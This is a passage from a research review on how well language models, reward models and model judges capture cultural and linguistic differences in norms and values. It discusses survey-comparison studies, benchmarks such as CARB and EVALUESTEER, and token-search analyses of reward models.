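| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | .86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | .83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | .83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | .87 |

Some of the mismatch is survey noise, since a typical average is based on only 54 ratings. Correcting for this noise raises compression to 0.47–0.54 and the correlations across societies to .26–.40, which are still low.

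The models did well at ordering the 150 scenarios within a single society, as the last column shows. Eriksson and colleagues also found that, in the average society, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the local average than 82% of local respondents did, and GPT-5.4 came closer than 46% did. In the society where each model did worst, it came closer than between 2% and 17% of respondents, depending on the model. Much of the success within societies probably reflects norms that most of the world shares, such as not shouting in anger at a funeral.

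The models understated the differences between societies but exaggerated the differences between behaviours. Inside each society, they spread their ratings 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did, so caution with numbers doesn't by itself explain the understatement. It is unclear from the study whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out.

The human data come from volunteers, mostly students, rather than representative samples. This is a real weakness, but it probably doesn't explain such low correlations. The survey's national averages for belief in God correlated at .85 with those from representative surveys, and GPT-5 did hardly any better when the researchers asked it about university students and compared its estimates with the students' own ratings (.30 against .28).

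### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

The models' answers correlated with the survey results much more strongly for some behaviours than for others. GPT-5's correlation across societies was .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but only .12 for using a mobile phone, .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The behaviours ranked in nearly the same order for the other three models.

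Eriksson and colleagues predicted that the models would do better on behaviours that survey respondents often called vulgar, such as kissing and flirting, and the results for all three later models confirmed this. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for how much societies differed on each scenario. It did not extend to behaviours that people objected to as inconsiderate or senseless.

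Their tentative explanation is that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity. I find this plausible only as a guess about text in general. A visitor's guide, for example, would probably mention kissing in public but not reading a newspaper in a restaurant. With only 15 behaviours, other explanations are possible.

This pattern is awkward for designers. A post office robot will rarely need to judge kissing, but it will constantly meet people who talk, argue, eat and use their phones, and the models barely distinguished between societies on most of these behaviors.

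### Richer societies and local languages

The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies. With each model's overall tendency to rate too high or too low in a society removed, the correlation between error and the Human Development Index ranged from −.52 to −.77.

Most of this apparent Western bias disappears after adjusting for two other properties of the societies. More developed societies tend to have norms closer to the world average, so a model that has learned only the average does better there. Their ratings also spread more widely across scenarios, which favours models whose own ratings are too spread out. When Eriksson and colleagues included both properties in the analysis, the standardised effect of development for GPT-5 was −0.14, compared with a simple correlation of −.75. No clear effect remained for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. The analysis can't fully separate development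 from spread, because the two are closely correlated (r = .71).

The researchers found similar evidence when they measured how much of each society's departure from the world average the models reproduced. All four models did best in Asia, and none did more than trivially better in the West than in Africa. The models don't seem to have special knowledge of what makes Western norms distinctive. Users in less developed societies still get larger errors, whatever the cause.

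Prompting in the local language helped modestly. In 16 societies, it raised the correlations across societies by .04 to .12 and made up 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation between societies. But when the researchers prompted four models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages, the extra variation matched the survey better in only two of the models.

People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, which made the two countries a useful comparison. None of the models reproduced the difference between them, in English or in Arabic.

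Other studies differ on how much language helps. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that prompting in a country's language can significantly improve how well answers match opinion there. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found that a model's moral judgments varied with the language but did not preserve the differences between nations. These findings can both be true, because answers can move closer to each country's opinions on average and still misrepresent the differences between countries.

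### When the prompt names no society

Designers often ask a judge whether behaviour was polite or acceptable without saying where it took place. To test which societies' norms the models apply in that case, Eriksson and colleagues asked each model to rate the same 150 scenarios with no society in the prompt. They then compared these ratings with the model's own estimates for each of the 90 societies.

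For three of the four models, the closest match was the model's estimate for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was Australia, at an average distance of 0.16 points per scenario, followed by the United States at 0.17. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest matches.

The models' default answers were close to their estimated American profile, but not because that profile was typical of the world. When the researchers ranked the models' 90 estimated profiles by how typical they were, the United States came between 40th and 81st. The default answers were also closer to the American profile than to the average of all the estimated profiles.

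The researchers then compared the default with people's actual survey ratings. Americans' ratings ranked between 4th and 24th closest out of 90, depending on the model. They should have ranked first if the models had simply absorbed American norms. The default therefore matched the models' representation of American views better than it matched Americans' actual ratings.

This result changes how to read the earlier studies, because "the model has American values" combines two claims, that the model assumes an American setting when nobody names one and that it describes American norms correctly. The evidence here is fairly good for the first claim, but the second is only roughly true. A ranking of 4th is still close, and the American respondents were not a representative sample, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. Still, an agent trained on such a default could seem slightly off to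 people in Ohio as well as to people in Jakarta.

Adding a country to the prompt is only a partial fix. It moves the model away from its default, but the resulting differences between societies are on average less than half as large as they should be, and often in the wrong direction.

### Claude in twenty languages

Survey questions are artificial, so it also helps to study how models behave in ordinary use. Tran's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude is friendlier in some languages than in others. The original study is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*.

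The company sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, such as commenting on a plan. The sample covered three models and 20 languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each response expressed. The researchers then reduced these labels to four axes and controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

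Claude's answers varied most between languages on an axis from warmth to rigour. They were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where Claude used more polite language and affirmed people's ideas more often. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality.

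These are real conversations, which is a big advantage over questionnaires. However, the four axes capture only 15% of the variation, and The Decoder points out that the labelling model came from the same family as the models under study. Anthropic checked the labels for language bias but couldn't fully rule it out.

The study also has no human benchmark. Hindi speakers may want warmer feedback, or Claude may be following a stereotype of what they want. Anthropic says it doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable. A judge with the same tendency might grade identical work more kindly in Hindi than in Russian, but the study examined conversations, not grading.

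### How much depends on the format

The main criticism of survey comparisons is that a model's answers depend too much on how researchers ask. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed only the presentation of 180 opinion questions, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers of 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, and these changes often moved the models' answers by more than that.

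Libovický found something similar with smaller models. He measured the mean squared difference across questions between a model's answers and a country's, and between the answers of pairs of countries. The difference was 0.009 between the United States and Britain, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the most different pair. When one Mistral model reasoned before answering, it differed from the American data by 0.022 if he sampled many answers, but by 0.188, more than the difference between Germany and Iran, if it always produced the most probable next word.

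Khan and colleagues also told models to answer as people from particular countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers differed from people's answers by, on average, about six times as much as answers from different countries differed from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to about twice as much. This is consistent with the improvement that Tao and colleagues found, because a prompt can improve the match and still leave a large gap.

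Another of their experiments matters more for rewards. The models assessed pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. On three of six cultural dimensions, their preferences differed significantly depending on whether they rated each letter separately or compared the two directly. Designers must also choose whether a judge scores behaviour or compares it, and that choice could affect which cultural style the agent learns.

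The other experiment revisited a report that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. When Khan and colleagues forced the model to choose, its answers ranked the countries. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. They conclude that the ranking came from the format, which is a good reason not to attribute it to the model's underlying values. But the preference data used to fit rewards often come from forced choices too, and a reward fitted to such choices would still contain the ranking.

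Later studies differ on how serious the problem is. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings, reversed the order of its options and found that models' scores hardly changed, with a correlation of .93 between the two versions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that the position of the options noticeably affected several models, and *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found the same for option labels and order. Randomising the order is easy and removes some of the problem.

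Khan and colleagues say that their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid, and some findings hold up well, compression most of all. Eriksson and colleagues asked for a number rather than a choice from a list, and a format that raises every society's estimate by the same amount changes neither the compression nor the correlation. They also tried a more direct question and a scale from 0 to 100. Compression stayed between 0.39 and 0.55 across four models and three versions of the prompt. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* also found compression using a different questionnaire, on which models placed all countries close together near the middle of the scale.

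The broad Western lean of the default answers is probably real too, since it appears with different questions, models and methods. The exact positions are less trustworthy. Tao and colleagues varied how they described the respondent but not the order or form of the options, so GPT-4o's distance of 0.20 from Finland can't be given much weight. The resemblance to the models' own picture of the United States appeared in all four models, but the researchers tested it with only one wording. Country prompts often help on average, but a designer can't rely on them for any particular country.

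### From a survey answer to a reward

The models did worst at comparing the same act across societies, such as eating on a bus in Norway and eating on a bus in Nigeria. Training never requires that comparison, because it uses a reward to rank the acts available in one place. The correlation within a society is therefore more relevant, and it was .83 or higher on average.

If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of that size means the model puts roughly 81% to 84% of randomly chosen pairs of acts in the same order as local people. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation gives about 86% in Western societies and 79% in African ones. However, many random pairs are easy to order because one act is clearly more acceptable than the other. An agent that has already learned to avoid clearly unacceptable acts, such as shouting at a funeral, will mostly face choices between acts of similar acceptability,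 and the models are probably less accurate on those.

Compression can reverse such close choices even when a model ranks the societies correctly. Suppose people in society E rate one act 1.0, against a world average of 0, and people everywhere rate another act 0.7. People in E prefer the first act. A model that halves the differences between societies estimates their ratings as 0.5 and 0.7, so it ranks the second act higher. A policy that maximises this reward would always choose the act that people in E like less.

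The effect of other errors depends on the type of reward. All four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. A constant error cancels out in a reward fitted to comparisons, but it could lead a yes-or-no judge to reject behaviour that local people find just about acceptable. The exaggerated differences between behaviours would also strengthen training if a designer used the estimates directly as rewards. Multiplying every reward by 1.5 has the same effect as reducing the penalty for leaving the base policy to two-thirds of its size.

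All of this assumes that a judge model's verdicts draw on the information it has about a society, and no survey can establish that. A model could accurately estimate what people in Lima would say and still apply its default norms when judging whether a robot in Lima behaved well. Tao and colleagues similarly warn that although people's answers to value surveys correlate with their behaviour, a language model's answers may not.

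The gap is wider for a trained reward model, which outputs a single number and so can't answer survey questions. Training on preference data could have strengthened, weakened or replaced any leanings its base model showed in a survey. The only way to find out is to give the reward model responses that people in different societies would rank differently and see which ones it scores higher.

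## Scoring tests of reward models and model judges across cultures and languages

In a scoring test, researchers write a prompt and several responses, decide which response should rank highest, and check whether a reward model or judge ranks it first. The results are evidence about rewards rather than agents, and most of the responses are chat replies, not records of an agent's actions.

### Three reasons for a wrong score

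Suppose a reward model compares two accounts, written in Thai, of how a post office robot calmed a crying child. In one, the robot spoke softly. In the other, it patted the child on the head, which many Thais consider rude. The reward model gives the second account the higher score.

Poor language skill could explain this, if the model misread the Thai. Missing cultural knowledge could also explain it, if the model read the Thai correctly but lacked information about the custom about heads. Or the cause could be a difference in values, if the model had that information and still ranked a friendly touch above the custom, as most of its raters would have done.

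More Thai text should help with poor language skill, and facts about Thailand should help with missing knowledge. Neither helps with a difference in values. In that case, someone has to decide whose preference the reward should follow.

A researcher can roughly tell the cases apart by changing the input. If translating both accounts into English corrects the ranking, language was the problem. If adding a sentence about the custom corrects it, knowledge was the problem. If neither works, values are the most likely explanation, although a model may also ignore the added sentence. Most published tests report a single accuracy figure, which can combine errors from all three causes.

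### Choosing one response out of four

The largest test aimed at culture is the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark, or CARB, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Each of its 8,576 items consists of a prompt $x$, one winning response $w$ and three losing responses. A reward model $r$ gets the item right only if

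$$r(x,w)>\max\{r(x,l_1),\,r(x,l_2),\,r(x,l_3)\}$$

Guessing gets 25% of items right, compared with 50% in the more common pairwise tests. The format is harder because a model fails an item if it scores even one losing response above the winner. It also resembles best-of-N sampling, where a system samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Scores from the two formats aren't directly comparable. For example, a CARB score of 76.5% means that the winner beats a given loser between 77% and 92% of the time on average, depending on how often the model overrates more than one loser in the same item.

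CARB covers ten cultures, labeled by language. English stands for American and British culture, Spanish for Spain and Mexico, and Arabic for Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan. The items fall into four domains. Commonsense items cover customs, such as what to do before entering a Japanese home. Value items come from the World Values Survey, linguistic items cover idioms, and safety items use prompts from collections of toxic text.

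The researchers produced each winner by giving a strong language model the prompt and reference material about the right culture. They gave models material about the wrong culture to produce the losers, so a question about China might get an answer suited to Mexico. These answers work well as losers because they can be fluent and sensible but still describe the wrong place.

CARB uses reference material, rather than votes by people from the ten cultures, to determine which response wins. Three students checked a sample of 200 items per culture, with machine translation to help them read the languages. The researchers summarise the agreement as over 80%, but their detailed figures are 72% on whether the winners were culturally appropriate and 81% on whether the losers were factually wrong. Some of the errors that CARB counts against a reward model are therefore probably mistakes in CARB's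 own labels.

### Leading scores

Qwen3-235B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was prompted as a judge, had the highest average, with 76.5% of items right. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed with 75.9%, and seven of the top ten models were judges. The highest-scoring trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, came fifth with 73.0%. All of these models are now old, so their relative performance is more informative than their exact scores. Qwen3-235B also wrote some of the responses in the test, and any tendency to favour its own writing could have raised or lowered its score.

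Safety was the easiest domain for every model the researchers compared in detail. They take this as a sign that current reward models handle safety well, which is probably true, but the safety items may also need little cultural knowledge. For this domain alone, the researchers added models deliberately altered not to refuse, so many of the losing replies may be plainly harmful ones that people in most countries would reject.

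Values were the hardest domain, and accuracy there varied a lot between cultures. It's difficult to say which of the three failures this reflects. A reward model may lack information about most Vietnamese people's view of a question, or its training may have favoured a different answer. The items on values are also less reliable, because people within a country disagree about values much more than about whether to take off their shoes.

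### English is often not the best language

If reward models simply did best on the culture that supplied most of their text, they should score highest in English. Mostly they didn't:

| | Type | English | German | Chinese | Arabic | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | judge | 71.5 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | judge | 71.5 | 85.3 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | judge | 66.8 | 84.5 | 80.7 | 68.6 | 74.7 |
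| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | trained | 75.9 | 78.1 | 74.9 | 67.6 | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | trained | 77.5 | 75.3 | 71.9 | 66.9 | 71.0 |

Nine of the top ten models did best in German, and the other, a trained reward model called INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, did best in English. The seven judges among them scored 10 to 18 points lower in English than in German, while the three trained reward models did about equally well in both. All three trained reward models outscored all seven judges in English but scored below all of them in German.

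The German and English items are different questions, so this doesn't show that judges understand Germans better than Americans. The mix of domains also differs. Values, the hardest domain, make up 39% of the English, Spanish and Arabic items but only 24% of the items in each other language, and Qwen3-235B scored lowest in those three languages. The mix can only be part of the explanation, though. Even if a judge scored 40 points lower on values than on everything else, the extra values items would lower its English score by only about 6 points.

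Zhang and colleagues may have contributed to this by removing easy items, which they defined as prompts that two older, weaker models both answered correctly. Those models were much better at English than at Thai, so the filter may have left harder English questions. Neither this nor the mix of domains explains why the trained reward models coped. The researchers trace part of the judges' weakness to the English idiom items, where the responses differed subtly and judges without fixed criteria chose unreliably among several good candidates.

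On CARB, accuracy averaged over models followed the usual pattern of being higher and more consistent in languages with more training data. But none of the seven judges in the top ten was most accurate in English.

### Cultural content against surface features

A reward model can also pick the right response for a bad reason. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making four kinds of edits to responses and measuring how much the scores changed. They used 100 commonsense items each from Arabic, Chinese and Spanish cultures.

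As an invented example, suppose the response is "In China, people avoid giving clocks as gifts." One edit changes the cultural content, for instance by replacing "clocks" with "tea", which makes the statement false. The other three edits remove "In China", translate the response, or rephrase it, all of which leave the custom intact. If a reward model has learned the custom, its score should change a lot after the first edit and very little after the others.

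Of the ten models tested this way, only the best trained reward model and the two best judges behaved like this. The other seven reacted more to the surface edits than to the change in content. An agent trained on one of those seven could gain more reward by mentioning China than by getting the custom right.

The translation edit is less convincing than the others. Someone who asks a question in Arabic usually wants an answer in Arabic, so a lower score for an English answer may be reasonable. The label and rephrasing edits don't have this problem, and their effects are in the same direction. The measure for judges is also indirect, because the researchers recorded how probable each response was as the judge's own output rather than asking the judge for a new verdict.

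In another test, the researchers kept each prompt in its original language and translated the response into all ten languages. Scores for the same content varied with the language, and two of the trained reward models were biased towards English. Higher-scoring reward models were more consistent. CARB scores also predicted the results of training runs on cultural tasks. The researchers also developed Think-as-Locals, a method that trains judges to reason about the culture first.

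### Tests where the right answer doesn't change

A model's poor language skill is easier to isolate when the correct response is the same everywhere. In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated an English test of chat, safety and reasoning into 23 languages, assuming that the better response in English remained better in translation. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for judges and more than 8% for trained reward models.

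The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language. Tülu 2 13B, an open model trained on preference data, ranged from 73.6% in German to 57.5% in Persian. The ten best models lost the least on reasoning, at about 2 points, compared with around 6 on ordinary chat. Reasoning answers are easier to verify and chat leaves more room for taste, but judging chat also depends more on understanding the prose.

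Gureja and colleagues say that they did not aim to test cultural preferences, and their design would count a real cultural difference as an error. When they asked speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the translated responses, 80% to 87% of the choices matched the English labels. Most of the mismatches came from the safety items, where people preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated these as annotation errors and discussed them with the annotators, and agreement rose to 94–98%.

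Some of those choices probably were mistakes. But societies might also differ on how cautious a chatbot should be. In one item, an Indonesian speaker and a reward model disagreed about two responses to a request for help preparing valerian root or kava for anxiety. One response declined, and the other offered general guidance. Herbal remedies are common in Indonesia, so it isn't obvious that the English label should decide which response is better.

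In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) did something similar for judges that look at images. They tested 22 models on their benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, which covers 25 languages. In one item, the image showed a dog tied to a bench, and one of two descriptions mentioned an inscription that wasn't there. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the accurate description in English and the inaccurate one in French. The item involves no custom, so this is a failure of language skill or general reliability.

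GPT-5, the best judge, varied little across languages, averaging 81.3% and scoring between 80.6% and 82.5% in each. Most of the other judges did worst in Kazakh, the only language in the set that the researchers class as low-resource. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model, averaged 68.8% but scored only 62.0% in Kazakh. These figures come from the part of the benchmark with independent labels. GPT-5 supplied the labels for the other part, which uses charts, so scores there measure agreement with GPT-5.

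Poor translation can lower a model judge's score. When Laskar and colleagues replaced their translator with two weaker ones, the same judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, fell from an average of 68.8% to 64.4% and then to 58.1%. The ranking of the Qwen models did not change, which suggests that translation quality affects comparisons between judges less than it affects their absolute scores.

GPT-5's results suggest that poor language skill is becoming less of a problem for the strongest judges, at least in the 25 languages tested, which include no indigenous language of sub-Saharan Africa. Poor language skill is still a concern for designers who want a small, cheap judge, and cost matters when a judge has to score every episode of training.

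### African American Language

Comparisons between countries can't detect bias against groups within a country. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for bias against African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. They took preference data in mainstream American English, converted the prompts and responses to African American Language using rules that earlier researchers had checked with speakers, and scored both versions with 17 reward models.

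All 17 models were less accurate on the text converted to African American Language, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher than a reply that gave out a PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but the order reversed when it was in African American Language.

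The reward models also gave higher scores to mainstream English versions of the same responses, even when the prompt was in African American Language. An agent trained on such a reward would learn to answer everyone in mainstream English. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. But the reward models had no information about what a particular user wanted.

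The preference for mainstream English mostly disappeared on human-written text. Six models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the African American Language version, and two showed no clear preference. The reward models could therefore have been penalising odd machine output rather than the dialect. Speakers had rated the naturalness of the rules' output at only 3 out of 5, and one converted reply contained the word "uploat". But the human-written texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which differ from what reward models normally score. The evidence for a loss of accuracy on converted text is therefore fairly strong, but it remains uncertain whether the models are biased against the dialect in general.

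Whatever the cause, the most likely failure here is again one of language skill, since the preferences and the meaning of the responses were supposed to stay the same.

### Following a stated set of values

The clearest test for values, *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives the reward model information about the user's beliefs. It uses profiles built from real answers to the World Values Survey, with added style preferences, such as for long or short replies. Each profile is matched with pairs of responses that differ in values, style or both. Two replies to a question about family, for instance, might differ in how much importance they give it. Six models, four judges and two trained reward models, had to pick the response that suited the user.

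Without a profile, the best model chose correctly 42% of the time. With a full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, it reached about 75%. With only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy was above 99%.

The last figure partly reflects selection, because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had made no mistakes under those conditions. The gap still helps distinguish the failures. If a judge succeeds when it sees only "God is very important in my life" but fails when that statement is one of 200, it can evidently apply religious values but fails to find or use the relevant statement. A designer might do better by selecting a few facts about the user than by supplying everything.

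Designers rarely supply a profile, so the results without one matter more for most current rewards. Without a profile, all six models tended to pick responses that treated God as unimportant and put little weight on national pride or respect for authority. They leaned more moderately towards self-expression. This matches what Tao and colleagues found in GPT models' survey answers, and it is the most direct evidence here that the lean persists when a model scores responses instead of answering questions. The lean appeared in both the trained reward models and the judges.

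One reason for caution is that GPT-4o wrote all the responses. If its secular replies were more persuasive than its religious ones, the reward models might have been rewarding better writing. The prompts were also all in English, and the models didn't all lean the same way on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people.

When the researchers did not say whether to prioritise values or style, all six models favoured the response that matched the user's preferred style over the one that matched the user's values, by 33 percentage points on average. The imbalance remained when the user's profile contained equal numbers of statements about each. A post office robot could therefore be rewarded more for speaking warmly and briefly, as the customer likes, than for doing what the customer thinks is right.

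### Judges and local majorities in twelve countries

None of these benchmarks compares a judge's verdicts with the views of people in many countries on the same kind of behaviour. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) tried to do this in *CuBEs* for behaviour that safety researchers care about, including political bias, stereotyping and encouraging a user's delusions. They asked 60 people, five from each of 12 countries, to label 31 short scenes each as showing the behaviour, partly showing it or not showing it, which produced 1,860 labels.

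The scenes covered 11 questions about where a behaviour begins, including whether helping someone with a practical task counts as endorsing the belief behind it. In the Philippine scene, a user blames an illness on *usog*, a folk belief that a visitor can make someone sick. The AI rejects this and names medical causes, but helps the user keep a log of visits and symptoms for a doctor. Annotators could reasonably say that the AI takes *usog* seriously by helping with the log, or that it is just giving sensible medical advice.

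The majorities in all 12 countries gave the same answer to only one of the 11 questions. Annotators in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria, for example, were stricter than the rest about scenes that invoked a stereotype.

This is weaker evidence of cultural difference than it may appear, because 12 small panels can often fail to agree unanimously even when the countries don't differ. Suppose people in all 12 countries held the same view on every question, and each panel's majority reflected that view 80% of the time. All 12 majorities would then agree on only about 7% of questions, which is less than one in eleven.

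The panels were probably noisy, because people from the same country often disagreed. Ayad and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It counts "yes" versus "no" as a larger disagreement than "yes" versus "partly". The average within countries was 0.28, with 0.54 in Nigeria and only 0.10 in France, where a different five people might easily have produced different majorities. Each country's panel also rated its own scenes, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had adapted to local life, so some of the differences between countries may come from the scenes.

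Other features of the study could hide differences between countries. Everything was in English, including the scenes for Egypt, Germany and France. Online workers who can do this task in English are probably more educated and more used to foreign media than most people in their countries, and may be more like one another. The study therefore gives reason to think that people in different countries draw these lines differently, particularly where annotators agreed among themselves, but it doesn't show by how much.

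The researchers then compared four judges with the local majorities. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed best, with a weighted kappa of 0.633, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 0.631. Gemini's label matched the majority in 67.7% of cases. The judges agreed with majorities better than individuals agreed with each other, which isn't surprising because taking a majority removes some individual noise.

Judges agreed most with people in the countries where people agreed most with each other. A judge's mismatch with five French annotators who barely agree with each other is therefore weak evidence against the judge. But Ayad and colleagues also found that the judges' labels varied less between countries than people's did, staying near the most common view. Some of that difference must come from noise in the human labels, but it also fits the compression that Eriksson and colleagues found in estimates of everyday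 norms.

In their main experiment, the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to score 13 models' behaviour from 1 to 10, with and without a country in the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.8 for political bias when the scenario named no country, and 2.7 across the 12 countries. The researchers interpret this as a change in Claude's behaviour. The conversations did differ, since the scenarios without a country centred on American conservatives and progressives, while those set elsewhere brought in religion and colonial history. But the human labels covered the short scenes, not these conversations, so the judge may also have been worse at detecting bias in an Egyptian dispute than in an American one. If it was, and a designer used its scores as a reward, training would do little to discourage local forms of political bias in an agent used in Egypt.

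## Experiments that trace where a reward model's values come from

A reward model could pick up a cultural lean at any of three stages. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning, the main part of instruction tuning, then trains it to imitate example answers. Developers often turn the resulting model into a reward model by training it on raters' preferences. If the reward model prefers secular replies, as those in Ghate and colleagues' tests did, the cause could be the web text, the example answers or the raters. A designer who recruits raters in Jakarta may achieve little if the lean comes from pretraining and survives their ratings.

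### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

A reward model can score any answer, although it can't fill in a questionnaire itself. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability in a method called exhaustive token search. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, usually a word or part of one. The researchers took the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", added each token in the model's vocabulary in turn as the answer, and sorted the tokens by score.

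Testing every possible one-token answer took about 128,000 scores for a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3, and about 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2. The tokens included word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code. Because the search covers every token, it is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer. It is impractical for longer answers, since even two-token answers would require 16 billion scores with a vocabulary of 128,000.

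The researchers examined ten open reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public benchmark. Two came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but one was built on Gemma and the other on Llama. Variants of "love" scored highest in the Gemma-based model. In the Llama-based model, "freedom" scored highest, and "opportunity" and "discovery" also scored well. The researchers describe the Llama list as more "individualistic", a term psychologists also often use for WEIRD societies.

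This contrast is smaller than it sounds. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" at 3.36 and "LOVE" at 3.25. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.11 gives "freedom" only a 53% chance of being chosen over "LOVE". However, a policy that maximised this reward would never answer "love".

The lowest scores seem to come from a different stage of training. Both models scored some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", among the worst possible answers. The researchers think this probably comes from the preference data, where such words are disproportionately common in replies that raters rejected as unsafe. If so, preference data can make a reward model prejudiced even when the raters were trying to reject prejudice.

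Across the whole vocabulary, the choice of base model alone accounted for just over a quarter of the variation in how differently the reward models ranked tokens. When the researchers also accounted for how close two models were on the RewardBench leaderboard, that closeness had a weight of 0.69 and sharing a base model only 0.05, though the base model still added to the prediction. The two factors are hard to separate because the three highest-placed of the ten models were all built on Gemma. Most tokens are also nonsense as answers, so a ranking of all of them may mainly reflect how well a reward model separates sense from nonsense, while differences in values would show up among the sensible answers.

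### Agency and communion

In a 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues therefore looked only at words that express values. They used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated, covering two broad kinds of human concern. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", relate to achieving individual goals. Communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friends", relate to forming and keeping relationships.

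The researchers wrote 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They ran these on the same ten reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, and took the median rank of each group of words. When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. This suggests that the models were responding to the question, since a model that favored a word like "freedom" regardless of the question would rank it high for both.

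The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) were 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. The groups differ clearly but overlap a lot. If both sets of ranks follow bell curves, a random draw from the higher group beats one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

The Llama-based models' preference for agency is also only relative, since both they and the Gemma-based models had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five and none.

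A second dictionary covered five moral concerns. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Psychologists usually associate WEIRD societies with an emphasis on care and fairness over the other three concerns, and neither group of models fits that profile. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed as expected, so some of the other differences may reflect a general tendency to rank certain words highly.

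### The split before preference training

Model size could have caused some of the difference between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models in the ten-model comparison, because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues addressed this by examining the underlying language models directly.

They first recorded the probability that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model each gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists as answers. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same split as the reward models, and so did the pretrained versions, which had no training on example answers or preferences.

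Their next comparison used the formula for a policy trained with a penalty for leaving its starting point. Read backwards, the formula turns any two language models into a reward, namely the one that would train the first into the second. This reward is high for words that the second model makes more probable. If Gemma gives a word probability $p$ and Llama gives it probability $q$, the researchers scored it as

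$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q-\log p)$$

The first factor keeps the score low for words that both models are very unlikely to produce. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 40%. The difference in log probability is 1.4, and the score is 0.35. A junk token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a difference of 6.9, but its score is almost zero.

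To test the method, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and those ten words stood out in the scores. They then compared the small Llama and Gemma models on more than 85,000 shared tokens. "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size. The result was the same whichever model was larger, so size can't explain the split.

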